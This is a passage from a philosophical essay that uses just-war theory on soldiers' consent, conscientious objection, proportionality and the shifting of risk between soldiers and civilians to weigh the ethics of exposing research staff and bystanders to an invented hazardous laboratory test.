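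McMahan disputes the first condition. He argues that potential soldiers would have more reason to accept a rule requiring them to find out whether their cause was just, and to fight only if they could reasonably believe it was. Under that rule, there would be fewer unjust wars and fewer soldiers would die in them. He also sees no evidence that soldiers meet the third condition. Benbaji replies to both objections but does not defend the claim that the rules are fair.

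McMahan is more convincing on consent. A soldier can accept that no court will punish her enemies for fighting, but not agree that they may kill her. This legal immunity would be enough to explain why international law treats both sides alike. It would also give soldiers on the unjust side a reason to surrender, and it does not depend on anything the Polish recruits agreed to.

### Permission to the state

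A recruit does make an agreement with her own state. *Assembling an Army*, a paper on how states raise their forces, argues that a war can be unjust partly because of how the state got its soldiers. Its Argument from Consent has four steps:

1. It is unjust to cause someone to risk her life without her consent.
2. A nation that goes to war risks the lives of the members of its military.
3. If they do not consent to take part in the conflict, the nation risks their lives without their consent.
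4. It is therefore unjust for a nation to go to war without the consent of the members of its military.

If "military" is replaced by "staff" and "war" by "a hazardous test", the argument applies directly to the ten employees.

Defenders of conscription have to reject the first step. The political theorist William Galston holds that citizens of a broadly legitimate society owe it a fair share of the work of sustaining it, and that the state may force them to do their share when necessary. *Assembling an Army* answers, following the philosopher Michael Gorr, that a duty to contribute to a country's defence is not a duty to fight, since people could contribute in other ways, such as by paying taxes. Galston could reply that somebody has to fight, and that money is no use if nobody will enlist. That is a reason to conscript people when volunteers run out, but it does not give the state a general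 power to send its citizens to war.

Galston also thinks conscription shares the burden of defence more fairly. Gorr objected that a draft lottery gives everyone the same chance of selection but leaves the whole burden with those it selects. Conscripting everybody would avoid this, but the political theorist James Pattison thinks it would still be unfair in an unequal society, because people who have received little from society would have to give as much as those who have received a lot.

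A volunteer army also leaves the fighting to a few people, and those from disadvantaged backgrounds are far more likely to enlist, so these objections do not show that it is fairer. Its advantage is that those few have agreed to fight. If the organisation in the invented case drew lots for places on the test, it would share the risk evenly among its staff, but it would not have permission from the people it exposed.

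The paper makes one exception. A state may compel people to fight if the country faces imminent destruction and has too few soldiers to prevent it. The first step is therefore a strong presumption against risking people's lives without their consent, not an absolute rule. A research employer could seldom claim such an emergency, because it would have to show both that the danger was overwhelming and that nobody suitable would volunteer.

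### Recruitment and manipulation

Enlisting voluntarily is not enough to show valid consent if recruiters misled the recruit. According to *Assembling an Army*, an appeal to "serve your country" can be manipulative if it misrepresents what the war is for. *Military recruitment wrongs the young* makes a similar complaint about Britain, where the government launched an initiative in 2012 to promote a "military ethos" in schools. Pupils hear about the career benefits of joining the forces, but much less about the physical, psychological and moral risks. The British army accepts recruits from the age of 16, so some of these pupils will soon decide whether to enlist.

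*Assembling an Army* also raises concerns about patriotism, poverty and growing up near a military base, all of which make people more likely to enlist. These influences should be considered separately. A recruiter who hides the dangers of a posting undermines the recruit's consent in the same way as an employer who hides the dangers of a test. But someone who grew up near a base and admires soldiers may understand the job accurately. A poor recruit who joins for the college money may be getting an unfair bargain, but that alone does not invalidate her permission, just as it did not invalidate the permission of the indebted microbiologist when the organisation offered her $500.

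Under the paper's very demanding standard for just recruitment, a soldier must act on motives that are genuinely her own and adopt the aims of the particular conflict. One objection is that nobody forms their motives alone, since people get many of their values from their families and societies. The paper concedes that a less individualistic account of autonomy may be better, and that no state could guarantee fully autonomous consent from every soldier. As safeguards, it recommends that the state tell recruits how serious the reason for war is and what risks they can expect, tone down the language it uses to sell the war, and let soldiers object to particular wars.

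The safeguards are sensible, but the standard is too high even as an ideal. A laboratory technician may have no interest in the experiment and take part only for the extra pay. If she understands the danger and nobody has threatened her, the laboratory has her permission. People can agree to a risk without sharing the aims of those who expose them to it, and this should be true of soldiers too.

### Agreeing to serve and agreeing to a war

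The third step of the Argument from Consent concerns consent to a particular conflict, but most volunteers agree only to serve. *Assembling an Army* compares the volunteer to a firefighter who misses a personal commitment because of a fire. The paper does not count this as a harm to her, because she freely took a job in which such things happen. But she agreed to the job, not to that particular fire. If agreeing to the job is enough, the argument rules out most conscription but hardly limits where volunteers can be sent. If soldiers must consent to each war separately, hardly any volunteer army has fought justly.

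The problem is most acute in humanitarian interventions, in which a state uses force in another country, without that government's consent, to stop atrocities. Someone may enlist to defend her own country and then be ordered to protect strangers abroad. Governments know that the public may not accept soldiers' deaths in such a cause. McMahan (2009), in *Humanitarian intervention, consent, and proportionality*, recalls that the Clinton administration worked against efforts to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994 because it feared that American deaths would lose it votes.

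Baron, in *Dying for the state* (2010), complains that recent writers on just war have largely stopped asking when a state may oblige people to risk their lives for it. He traces this to the principle that only a proper authority may wage war. Once writers accept that the state has that authority, they assume it may also send people to fight. Augustine, one of the founders of the tradition, thought this connection needed a defence. He argued that a soldier who kills on lawful orders is not guilty of murder, and that one who refuses is guilty of desertion. Baron considers it an open question whether a state may oblige its citizens to fight in any war it chooses, and whether it matters that they volunteered.

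Baer gives a more definite answer in *The ultimate sacrifice and the ethics of humanitarian intervention* (2010). The philosopher Fernando Tesón had defended using volunteer armies for humanitarian wars, and Baer objects that he never specified what the volunteers had volunteered for. In Baer's view, a state may send an army on a humanitarian mission only if its members joined voluntarily and accepted such missions as one of the army's purposes. He suggests recruiting "humanitarian soldiers" specifically for this work. The public would still have to pay for them, because he thinks a state may make people give their money, but not their lives, to save foreigners from dire need.

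Baer also criticizes how NATO's leaders justified their 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo. They sometimes presented it as a security measure, but when deciding whether to risk troops, they said the public would not accept deaths for a humanitarian aim. If they had had soldiers who volunteered for humanitarian missions, they could not have held back on the grounds that enlistment did not cover such missions.

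McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, makes a similar proposal for a different reason. He is concerned less with what recruits agreed to than with whether they would fight. Soldiers are more tempted to avoid a war fought for strangers than one fought for their own families, and most people think a state may decline a humanitarian war that would bring it heavy losses. He therefore proposes an international force whose only job would be humanitarian intervention.

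Baer is right that a state needs permission for the kind of war it plans, but soldiers may have given it without joining a special force. An enlistment contract covers what both sides could reasonably take it to mean when the recruit signed. American recruits swear to obey the president's orders, and McMahan points out that the United States has seldom used force in self-defence since 1945, so a recruit can hardly assume that she will only defend American territory. Someone who joins an army that has never left its own borders can reasonably assume that she will only defend her country's territory, so her government should ask her before sending her abroad. Any army could avoid the doubt by describing its likely missions to recruits before they sign.

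### Moral exploitation

Even if a soldier's consent covers the war, the terms of her service may be unfair. The philosophers Michael Robillard and Bradley Strawser argue in *The Moral Exploitation of Soldiers* (2016), and later in the book *Outsourcing Duty* (2022), that the unfairness involves moral exploitation as well as pay and physical danger. A moral exploiter makes vulnerable people carry moral burdens, such as deciding whether to kill and living with responsibility for the result. On their account, civilians enjoy the protection of the armed forces while leaving these burdens to recruits, many of whom are very young or have few other prospects.

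Lionel McPherson, a philosopher at Tufts University, argued in *Boston Review* that the American government's incentives for volunteers make it likely that the burdens of service will fall on people with few opportunities. These incentives include cash bonuses, job training, college aid, pensions and a faster route to citizenship. In *Filling the Ranks*, Parry and Easton (2023) argue that to recruit fairly, a government has to consider how its policy distributes moral risk, meaning the risk of doing something seriously wrong.

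Lazar's *Volunteer Service* is more favourable to volunteering. He argues that if a country is justified in having its armed forces, the people it needs to staff them must usually be permitted to join. Even a justified army may need some people to take moral risks that nobody ought to take. In that case, Lazar thinks, everyone able to bear those risks should have an equal chance of bearing them, which would favour conscription. People who genuinely volunteer to take them would deserve to be celebrated for their moral courage.

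Lazar's praise is compatible with Robillard and Strawser's complaint. A soldier may be admirable for taking on a burden that other citizens were wrong to leave to her. Higher pay would help if the army were underpaying her for physical danger, but it would not make her less responsible for killing someone in an unjust war. Reducing the chance that she has to take part in one would be more useful.

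Research staff can face moral burdens too. A virologist who makes a pathogen more transmissible to study it may feel responsible if it later escapes, and a junior researcher is poorly placed to judge whether the project should go ahead. But most laboratory hazards threaten workers' health rather than their conscience, so the idea of moral exploitation applies to only some research jobs.

### Refusing a particular war

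Under American law, a soldier who thinks a particular war is wrong has no right to refuse to fight in it. Haile (2019) recounts that the Supreme Court held in *Gillette v. United States* (1971), during the Vietnam War, that conscientious objectors must oppose all war. *Immoral Military Service* argues that this makes volunteering wrong under present conditions, because recruits commit themselves to kill on command and have no legal right to refuse if they become convinced that the cause is immoral.

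In his 2013 essay, McMahan defends a less drastic conclusion. He thinks volunteering is morally risky because soldiers nearly always obey when their government orders them into an unjust war. They often lack the facts, their training discourages them from questioning orders, and they expect punishment if they refuse. But most countries need an army, so he proposes selective conscientious objection, which would legally allow serving soldiers to refuse to fight in a particular war on moral grounds. This would make volunteers less likely to end up killing for an unjust cause. It could also deter governments from starting unjust wars, since they would be deeply embarrassed if large numbers of their own soldiers refused to fight. Soldiers already have to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, even during combat.

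Charles Dunlap, a retired Air Force general, replied in Boston Review that the proposal would destroy civilian control of the military. A democracy decides whether to go to war through its laws and elections, and he thinks soldiers may not choose their wars, just as citizens may not choose which laws to obey. He imagined armed forces announcing that they would fight only against Muslims, people of color and gay people. McMahan pointed out in his closing reply there that he had defended a right to refuse a war, not a right to start one. It is generally worse to do harm than to allow it, so the importance of civilian control may justify forbidding soldiers to fight an unauthorised war without justifying forcing them to fight an unjust one.

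Shannon French, a military ethicist, compared soldiers to executioners in her Boston Review response. An executioner does not decide who is guilty, and if the courts condemn an innocent person, nobody tries the executioner for murder. She thinks voters should hold their leaders responsible for unjust wars instead of passing the responsibility to already overburdened soldiers. But her comparison supports McMahan's case more than hers, because United States federal law lets prison staff decline to take part in federal executions on moral or religious grounds, and the justice system still functions. McMahan also doubts that a vote can create a permission to kill outsiders. If a group of stateless people had no right to kill the citizens of a neighbouring country, they could not acquire one by founding a democracy and voting for an invasion.

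Fewer than one in 200 Americans had served in Iraq or Afghanistan, and Matt Gallagher, a former army captain, argued in Boston Review that selective objection would let everyone else blame twenty-year-old privates for the country's wars. He feared that thoughtful people might then stop enlisting. McMahan replies that soldiers are morally responsible for fighting in an unjust war whether or not the law lets them refuse, and that a legal right to refuse would spare them a choice between serious wrongdoing and severe punishment. This is a good answer about what soldiers owe, but it does not show that the public would treat them fairly.

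The most serious worry about letting soldiers refuse to fight is that the state might be unable to defend itself. Ryan argued in 2011 that soldiers in a democracy have a duty to obey because an army that chooses which wars to fight cannot reliably protect democratic institutions. McMahan concedes that the problem may be even worse than Ryan thought. Dictatorships can lie to their soldiers and punish refusal harshly, so a right to refuse might weaken democracies more than their enemies. But he finds it hard to think of a just war of self-defence that a democracy lost because its soldiers had moral objections. Soldiers tend to believe their own side is right, even when it is wrong, and people seldom need persuading to resist an invasion.

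The historical record supports McMahan less strongly than he suggests, because soldiers in the past had little legal freedom to refuse. He grants that the record partly reflects the traditional belief that soldiers do no wrong merely by fighting in an unjust war. But he thinks trust, loyalty and self-interest would leave soldiers reluctant to judge their own country's war unjust even if they gave up that belief. He also accepts that humanitarian wars would become harder to fight and that a state probably could not allow refusals during combat. With those limits, his proposal seems worth its risks. Korb, a former Pentagon official, criticised McMahan for failing to distinguish wars of choice from wars of necessity. A cautious government could start by allowing soldiers to refuse only wars of choice.

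### The price of refusing

Some soldiers would claim a moral objection simply to avoid danger, and McMahan sees no good solution. He would test whether objectors were sincere and their reasons plausible, and he would impose some burden even on those who passed, such as unpleasant duties or repaying part of their wages. He admits the burden would be unjust to people who were right to refuse.

The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee argued in Boston Review that successful objectors should face no penalty. If the law assesses whether a soldier's reasons are good, she argued, it is really giving the soldier a duty to refuse unjust wars, and nobody should be penalised for doing their duty. She thinks sincerity is easier to recognise than McMahan supposes, because sincere objectors tend to speak up in advance, accept that others will see them refuse, and try to persuade people that they are right. She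 also recommends that soldiers be able to raise objections with officers outside their direct chain of command, that independent bodies judge the objections, and that ombudspersons support the objectors.

McPherson proposed a middle course in which objectors would repay the cost of their training, less an amount for any time they had served in the war, and perhaps do a few months of community service. McMahan agreed that some of what he had called penalties could count as compensation to taxpayers.

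It is fair to require a soldier to repay what she received for promising to fight if the war is one her promise covered. It is unfair if the government has broken its side of the agreement by ordering her into an unjust war. Similarly, if an employee leaves a hazardous test because the organisation concealed a danger from her, the organisation may not charge her for leaving. Brownlee's independent channels would also be useful in a laboratory, where the person who hears a technician's objection is often the scientist whose experiment would stop.

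### How far employees resemble soldiers

Soldiers and research staff both agree to work for an institution that will later decide which dangers they face and usually knows more about those dangers than they do. Both may join because they have few alternatives. The limits on what a recruit's general agreement covers therefore apply to employees too.

The most obvious difference between soldiers and employees is the freedom to resign. An American recruit normally takes on a military obligation of eight years, part of it in the reserves, and desertion in wartime can in theory carry the death penalty. The microbiologist can resign after four months. An employer therefore has better evidence of continuing consent than an army does, because its staff could have left and did not. This evidence is weaker when leaving is difficult, and a scientist whose visa depends on her employer may be closer to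 the soldier's position than her contract suggests.

The argument also changes because hazardous research involves no attacker. A pathogen has no duties, so the only permission that matters is what the microbiologist has allowed her employer to do. An army can often say that the enemy created the danger and that it had to respond, but a laboratory usually creates the danger itself by choosing to run the experiment. The laboratory therefore has less excuse for exposing people who have not agreed.

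Employers can also ask for much more specific consent than armies can. When a recruit enlists, her government may not know whom it will be fighting in five years, and it cannot publish its battle plans, so the army needs broad consent. A laboratory can usually describe the work and its risks before anyone starts, so it does not need to rely on a vague clause in an old contract.

The last difference is who benefits. A soldier who fights off an invasion protects her own family and home along with everyone else's, which gives her a strong reason to accept the risk. Research that protects the public from a dangerous disease may give staff a similar reason, though their own share of the benefit is usually tiny. A company that runs a hazardous test mainly to get a profitable product to market sooner cannot appeal to this reason. It can still ask for volunteers, but it has to offer them something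 else that makes the risk worth taking.

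## Proportionality and who should bear the risk

An organisation can often find volunteers for a dangerous test by paying them enough. Suppose each of the ten employees accepts $10,000 to join, knowing that the test's only purpose is to settle a bet between two directors. They have waived their claims against being exposed, so none of them can complain that they were exposed without permission. It would still be wrong to take a nearly 1 in 100 chance of making somebody seriously ill to settle a bet.

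Proportionality is therefore a separate requirement from consent. The organisation decides whether to create a risk, and it needs a good enough reason to do so even when volunteers are willing to accept it. It usually knows far more than its staff about how much good a test is likely to do, so volunteers rely on its judgement. A volunteer's illness also harms people who did not consent, such as the volunteer's children.

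### Narrow and wide proportionality

In *Killing in War*, McMahan distinguished two kinds of proportionality. Narrow proportionality applies to people who are liable to some harm because of what they have done. If a man tries to break your arm, you may hit him to stop him but not kill him, because he is not liable to that much harm. Wide proportionality applies to people who are not liable to any harm. If you can stop the attacker only by knocking over a passer-by, you may do it only if you prevent much more harm than you cause her.

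The number of people harmed matters differently for attackers and for innocent people. In *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005), Hurka observes that someone may kill any number of attackers if that is the only way to save an innocent life. Each attacker is liable to be killed, so killing nine does not make it wrong to kill a tenth. Harm to innocent people does add up, so an air force may be able to justify bombing a vital munitions factory if a few civilians nearby will die, but not if thousands will.

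The ten employees fit neither category well. Like the passer-by, they are not liable to harm, so narrow proportionality does not apply to them. But they have waived their claim against being hurt, while the passer-by still has one that only a much greater good can override. The organisation therefore does not have to override the employees' rights, and only has to judge whether the test is worth the illness it may cause. That depends on how much an illness counts when the person who gets it had agreed to the risk.

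### How much consented harm counts

One answer is that harm counts fully even when the person consented to the risk. The microbiologist's illness would be just as painful and last just as long whether or not she had signed a form. On this view, her consent affects whether the organisation wrongs her but not how bad it is for her to fall ill. But if the organisation had to expose either ten volunteers or ten strangers to the same danger, the expected harm would give it no reason to choose the volunteers. A defender can reply that the strangers' rights already give it a reason, so the harm need not be weighted differently.

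Hurka prefers to discount soldiers' deaths when judging whether a war is proportionate. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, he imagines a country that can prevent terrorists from killing 10,000 of its civilians only by fighting a war in which 15,000 of its soldiers will die. He expects most people to think the country may fight. If they are right, and nothing else justifies the war, a soldier's death must count less than two-thirds as much as a civilian's. Hurka attributes this discount to what he thinks volunteers give up when they enlist.

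The example is weak evidence about consent, though, because people could approve of the war for other reasons. They may think that a soldier's job is to protect civilians, or that giving in to terrorists would encourage more attacks. Bazargan-Forward's comparison of 100 deaths among people who consented with 75 other deaths had a similar problem.

Hurka also considers soldiers who did not freely choose to serve. On what he calls the hardline view, their deaths are discounted as much as volunteers' deaths, because even a conscript could have fled the country or gone to prison. On the softline view, the less voluntary the enlistment was, the smaller the discount. The softline view is more plausible for employees. An organisation should not give an employee's illness less weight because she could, in theory, have given up her job and visa. If it obtained her consent by an unfair threat, it should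 apply no discount.

A third answer is that harm a person has consented to should not count in the calculation. A mountain guide does not have to work out whether a summit is worth the danger to an experienced client who has decided to climb it. If the guide judged that the view was not worth the risk and refused, the client could fairly object that this was for her to decide. Similarly, an organisation that counts the microbiologist's risk against the test after she has accepted that risk may seem to be overruling her about her own life.

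This view works best when the people taking a risk also get the benefit and can judge how much it is worth. The climber gets the summit, but the public gets most of the benefit of the test, and the microbiologist has to trust the organisation's forecast of it. If her illness were left out of the calculation, the organisation would also have no reason to protect her once she had signed. Hurka thinks that when civilians deliberately stand around a military target to deter an attack, their deaths probably count for less. But he also thinks an army should still choose an equally valuable target with nobody around it, which implies that their deaths count for something. The microbiologist's illness should count for at least as much, because those civilians are wrongly shielding an enemy and she has done nothing wrong.

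Someone who thinks consented harm does not count could reply that the microbiologist agreed only to the danger the test needs. Her illness would then count while the organisation was choosing its methods and stop counting afterwards. But the organisation often has to decide whether a safer method is worth a delay, and it cannot do that without giving her illness some weight.

A discount is therefore the most plausible answer, and it should be small when the employee had poor alternatives or stands to gain little. Nobody has found a principled way to quantify it.

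### What counts as a good reason

Hurka argues that the benefits that count in a war's favor are mainly those involved in the aims that justify it, such as stopping an invasion, while almost every kind of harm counts against it. In his example, a war would lift the world out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. That is a real benefit, but a country may not kill people for it. Nor may it count the pleasure of soldiers who are bored with training and eager to fight.

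The same restriction makes sense for research that endangers bystanders. Protection from a disease can help justify a small risk to people who live near a laboratory, but selling a product sooner cannot. Pay can be a good reason for an employee to accept a risk because she receives it, but it does not help justify exposing her neighbour.

A harm may also depend on someone else's wrongdoing, as when an employee breaks quarantine after an accident and infects a shopkeeper. Hurka points out that if other people's wrong choices always removed one's own responsibility, almost nothing could make a just war disproportionate, since an aggressor always acts wrongly by fighting back. A NATO war over the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 could then have been proportionate even if NATO had known that a nuclear war would follow. Hurka leaves open whether such choices should reduce responsibility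 without removing it. An organisation should count the shopkeeper's illness in full, because it can predict that staff will sometimes break quarantine and it writes the rules meant to stop them.

### Troops who cannot freely refuse

Proportionality becomes more important when people cannot refuse. In December 2010, the JASONs, a group of scientists who advise the American military, proposed using genetic technology to improve troops' health and performance. *Ethical, Legal, and Policy Issues in Military Genomics* (Mehlman, 2013) warned that the command structure makes it hard for service members to consent voluntarily and may undermine even a limited role for consent.

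Mehlman and Li (2015), in *Ethical, Legal, Social, and Policy Issues in the Use of Genomic Technology*, proposed two other principles to bind commanders. Paternalism makes commanders responsible for the welfare of their troops, and proportionality requires that the military benefit be large enough to justify the risk to them. Together, these principles would give soldiers much of the protection that consent gives civilian patients. A civilian can decline a dangerous drug that offers little benefit, but if a soldier has to take it, someone else must judge whether the benefit justifies the risk.

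In *Military genomic testing* (2014), the philosopher Charles Pence replied to a version of the article published that year. He agreed with both principles but argued that they set a much higher bar than people may realise. Commanders cannot judge whether a genetic test is worth its risks unless they know how accurately particular genes predict particular traits. They know this for some conditions. For example, people with an inherited shortage of the enzyme G6PD can suffer a dangerous loss of red blood cells if they take certain malaria drugs, so testing troops for the shortage before sending them to a malarial region is easy to justify. A test to predict which soldiers would cope with combat would need much better evidence than anyone has for most complex traits.

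Pence's point applies outside genetics. A commander or a laboratory director who has no idea how dangerous a procedure is cannot show that it is proportionate. Consent is still possible in such cases, because a well-informed volunteer can knowingly accept an uncertain risk.

Proportionality cannot fully replace consent even when the evidence is good. It may show that somebody should take a risk without showing that this soldier should. Two soldiers with the same chance of a side effect, such as infertility, may also care about it very differently. A commander who wants a mission to succeed is not an impartial judge of whether the danger is worth it, so someone outside the chain of command should check that judgment.

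For a research employer, Mehlman and Li's proposal is most useful as a safeguard when an employee's freedom to refuse is in doubt. A laboratory can usually give its staff a real choice, which an army often cannot. The laboratory should not pressure a doctoral student to join a test and then defend itself by saying the risk was proportionate.

### Two plans for the test

Suppose the organisation can run the invented test in two ways. Under plan A, the ten employees work in a sealed room, and each has the familiar 1 in 1,000 chance of serious illness. Plan B uses powerful ventilation, which cuts each employee's risk to 1 in 5,000 but carries a little contaminated air past the filters and into the surrounding streets. The expected number of serious illnesses is:

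| | Staff | Bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| Plan B | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.007 |

Let *w* be the weight given to an employee's illness compared with a bystander's. If *w* is 1, the two count equally, and if *w* is 0, the employee's illness does not count. The weighted risk of illness is then 0.010*w* + 0.001 under plan A and 0.002*w* + 0.005 under plan B.

| Weight of staff harm | Cost of plan A | Cost of plan B | Better plan |
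|---|---|---|---|
| *w* = 1 (counts fully) | 0.011 | 0.007 | B |
| *w* = 0.5 (counts half) | 0.006 | 0.006 | Tie |
| *w* = 0 (drops out) | 0.001 | 0.005 | A |

Switching from plan A to plan B reduces expected illnesses among staff by 0.008 and increases them among bystanders by 0.004. Because 0.004 is half of 0.008, the plans tie at *w* = 0.5, where an employee's illness counts half as much as a bystander's. Anyone who gives employees' illnesses more weight than that should prefer plan B on this calculation.

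The examples from war do not settle the choice between plans A and B. Hurka's case of the 15,000 soldiers, even if sound, shows only that the weight is below two-thirds, and Bazargan-Forward's shows only that it is below three-quarters. The weight could still be 0.6, which favours plan B, or 0.4, which favours plan A.

The totals also don't show how the risk is spread. If 5,000 people live near the laboratory, plan B gives each of them a 1 in a million chance of illness, while plan A gives each employee a 1 in 1,000 chance. Someone who thinks it is especially bad to put a large risk on one person has a further reason to favour plan B.

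The better plan may still be too harmful to justify running the test. If the results will probably prevent five serious illnesses, either plan is easily proportionate. But if a minor test will prevent only 0.003 illnesses on average, Plan B is disproportionate however much the staff's consent counts, because it will cause an average of at least 0.005 illnesses among bystanders. Plan A could be proportionate only if *w* were below 0.2. Even this limit is generous to the organisation, since Hurka and many others think that harm caused counts for more than an equal amount of harm prevented.

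### A safer but slower plan

Suppose a plan C uses a weakened form of the material and takes two years instead of one. Its expected number of illnesses is 0.001 among staff and 0.0005 among bystanders. Plan C is safer than A and B for both groups, so its weighted total of expected illnesses is lower at every value of *w*.

If the extra year does little harm, plan A fails the necessity requirement and the organisation has to use plan C, even if the test will prevent five illnesses and plan A would therefore be proportionate. A plan can also meet the necessity requirement but be disproportionate. An article on human shields in the online journal Just Security describes a fighter who takes refuge in a hospital, where even the most precise weapons available would kill half the patients. Using the most precise weapon would not make the attack lawful, because precautions govern how to attack and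 proportionality governs whether to attack at all. Likewise, a laboratory cannot defend a reckless experiment by saying it used the safest available method.

Delay usually does some harm. Suppose people will go unprotected during plan C's extra year, leading to 0.003 more illnesses on average. If staff illnesses count fully, plan C leads to 0.0045 expected illnesses in total, which is still fewer than plan A's 0.011 or plan B's 0.007. If they count for nothing, plan C's total is 0.0035 and plan A's is only 0.001. The organisation would then be right to expose each employee to ten times as much risk as she needed to take, for a small benefit to other people. This is a good reason to count harm to employees even when they have consented to the risk.

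In an epidemic, the extra year might instead lead to a hundred more illnesses, which would easily justify a faster plan. A company merely in a hurry to sell its product could not use this argument. British law is stricter than a simple comparison of burden and risk. Since a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed, courts have expected employers to take a precaution unless its burden would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

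### The argument about Gaza

If there is no plan C, the organisation has to choose between endangering its staff and endangering the public. Armies face a similar choice when the tactics that are safest for soldiers are more dangerous for civilians. In the Kosovo war, NATO's pilots flew above 15,000 feet to stay out of range of anti-aircraft fire, which made their bombing less accurate. No NATO personnel died in combat, but the bombs killed more civilians than they would have from a lower altitude.

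McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, argues that the usual tests do not settle such cases. He imagines an attack that would save several thousand people but kill a couple of civilians. The army could spare those civilians by attacking differently, but four of its soldiers would die. The first method is proportionate, and no equally effective method would kill fewer innocent people overall, but it is still an open question whether the soldiers should use it. McMahan concludes that just war theory needs a separate principle for distributing harm among defenders, the people they defend and bystanders.

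In 2005, Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued that a state should put the safety of its own civilians above that of its soldiers, but put its soldiers' safety above that of foreign civilians in places it does not effectively control. They wrote that a soldier is "a citizen in uniform" and that a state has a special duty to protect its citizens. Many Israelis believed that their articles influenced the invasion of Gaza in 2008–2009, in which ten Israeli soldiers and more than a thousand Palestinians died.

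Walzer and the philosopher Avishai Margalit replied that only the difference between soldiers and civilians matters. They imagined the militia Hezbollah seizing an Israeli kibbutz, a communal village, and holding hostages there. The hostages might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah had brought in as shields. Margalit and Walzer thought that Israeli soldiers should take the same risks to avoid killing the hostages in all four cases. Soldiers are trained to injure others and protect themselves, they argued, so they should not shift the danger onto people without that training.

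McMahan agrees with Margalit and Walzer's conclusion but finds faults in both sides' arguments. Kasher and Yadlin say that a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's, but McMahan points out that this does not give it priority over other lives. The state's duty to protect its soldiers also cannot give them permission to endanger other people. McMahan compares the state to a mother who sends her son on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty to look after him does not entitle him to hurt them. And if a state may not demand a sacrifice from its own citizens for their defence, it certainly may not impose that sacrifice on foreigners, so it may have to accept defeat.

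Against Margalit and Walzer, McMahan repeats his view that posing a threat does not by itself make someone a fair target. He also objects that they treat all civilians alike. Suppose a government plans to kill 50 of its 100 civilian prisoners, chosen at random. A rescue force can save them, but only by killing either five of the prisoners or five neutral civilians. McMahan thinks it should choose the rescue that kills five prisoners, because that still raises each prisoner's chance of survival from 50 to 95 per cent, while the neutral civilians would gain nothing from either rescue.

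Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, responded to a later essay in which Walzer asked soldiers to accept "some risk" to reduce civilian deaths. They denied wanting soldiers to face no risk, and said the choice was between justified and excessive risk. They thought "some risk" was too vague for an army because its commanders have to coordinate many people. They placed responsibility for civilian deaths mainly on the terrorists who fight from among civilians, and noted that Israel had made more than 150,000 telephone calls during the Gaza operation to warn people to leave.

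Kasher and Yadlin's best point is that a state must have a compelling answer when a soldier asks what justifies the danger of a mission. They add that volunteering does not justify every use of volunteers, just as the existence of willing slaves would not justify slavery. This is a good argument against wasting soldiers' lives, and an employee is entitled to ask an employer the same question. But it does not show that the state may protect its soldiers by putting other people at greater risk, and Kasher and Yadlin do not answer McMahan's objection to that step in their reply.

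### Why soldiers should take more risk

McMahan offers three reasons for soldiers in a just war to take extra risks rather than endanger civilians. The first is that it is their job. Suppose a gang is beating someone up, and a rescuer can avoid personal risk only by intervening in a way that slightly injures the victim. A passer-by may do this, but a police officer should take the risk instead. Most volunteer soldiers accepted a similar duty when they enlisted. McMahan is uncertain whether people who enlisted only because they were poor have this duty, and thinks that people conscripted unjustly do not acquire it from their role.

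His next reason is that killing is generally worse than letting someone die. A soldier who calls in an air strike on an occupied building to save himself kills the people inside. If he takes the more dangerous route and the enemy shoots him, he has killed no innocent person. Finally, soldiers who defend their own country often have ties to the civilians they protect, and they are better trained and equipped to face danger.

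These reasons have limits. McMahan allows rescuers to shift some of the danger onto the people they are rescuing, who stand to gain, but he thinks NATO went much too far in Kosovo by shifting almost all of it. He also accepts that an army may sometimes protect its soldiers at civilians' expense if losing them would let the enemy kill even more innocent people.

Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, is more sceptical of the last exception. He argues that a soldier's life should not count twice, as a human life and as a military asset. If soldiers get extra weight because they might save lives later, so should a civilian who might have become a surgeon. This is a good reason not to give every soldier extra weight, but it does not rule out McMahan's exception, because the value of a town's last few defenders is not speculative if the town will certainly fall without them.

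Luban's risk transfer ratio is the extra risk that a tactic imposes on civilians divided by the risk it spares soldiers. He applies it to Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had orders to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out, although this gave armed Germans a chance to shoot him. If one occupied cellar in ten holds Germans, and they would hit him half the time, the warning exposes him to a 5 per cent risk. Without it, he would kill or injure civilians in nine occupied cellars out of ten, so the ratio is 90 to 5, or 18 to 1. Luban gets 20 to 1 because he counts the civilians' risk as 100 per cent, without allowing for the cellars that hold Germans.

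Luban thinks soldiers may never choose a tactic with a ratio above 1, because soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal worth. Equal worth alone would permit a tactic with a ratio below 1, which spares soldiers more risk than it adds for civilians. But Luban thinks soldiers should often reject even these tactics, because accepting danger to protect the innocent is part of their professional honour and because they are responsible for the violence that creates the danger. The size of the risk also matters. If shouting a warning had given Richards a 50 per cent chance of death or injury, Luban would call the warning heroic and not a duty.

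### From the battlefield to the laboratory

Switching from plan A to plan B has a risk transfer ratio of 0.004 to 0.008, or 0.5. If only equal worth mattered, the organisation could choose plan B. Whether it should still keep the danger inside the laboratory depends on which of the other arguments about soldiers apply to its staff.

The argument from role applies to staff who agreed to dangerous work, but less strongly than to soldiers. A microbiologist's job includes keeping dangerous material away from the public, so she should follow containment rules even when doing so is uncomfortable or somewhat risky. But she has not promised to accept whatever danger would make the public safest. Luban admires the workers who stayed at the Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 tsunami, some of whom expected to die, but he recognises that their heroism went beyond any duty. An employer may not make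 plans that depend on such heroism.

Luban's argument about causing danger does not depend on consent. In his civilian examples, if a company's blasting or chemical shipment goes wrong, the person who created the hazard should not run away and leave bystanders to face it. A laboratory also creates its own hazard, but the organisation chose to run the test, and a junior technician may have had no say in it. The argument therefore gives the organisation a strong reason to bear the burden itself, by paying for better filters, moving the laboratory or giving up the test, and much less reason to make the technician bear it.

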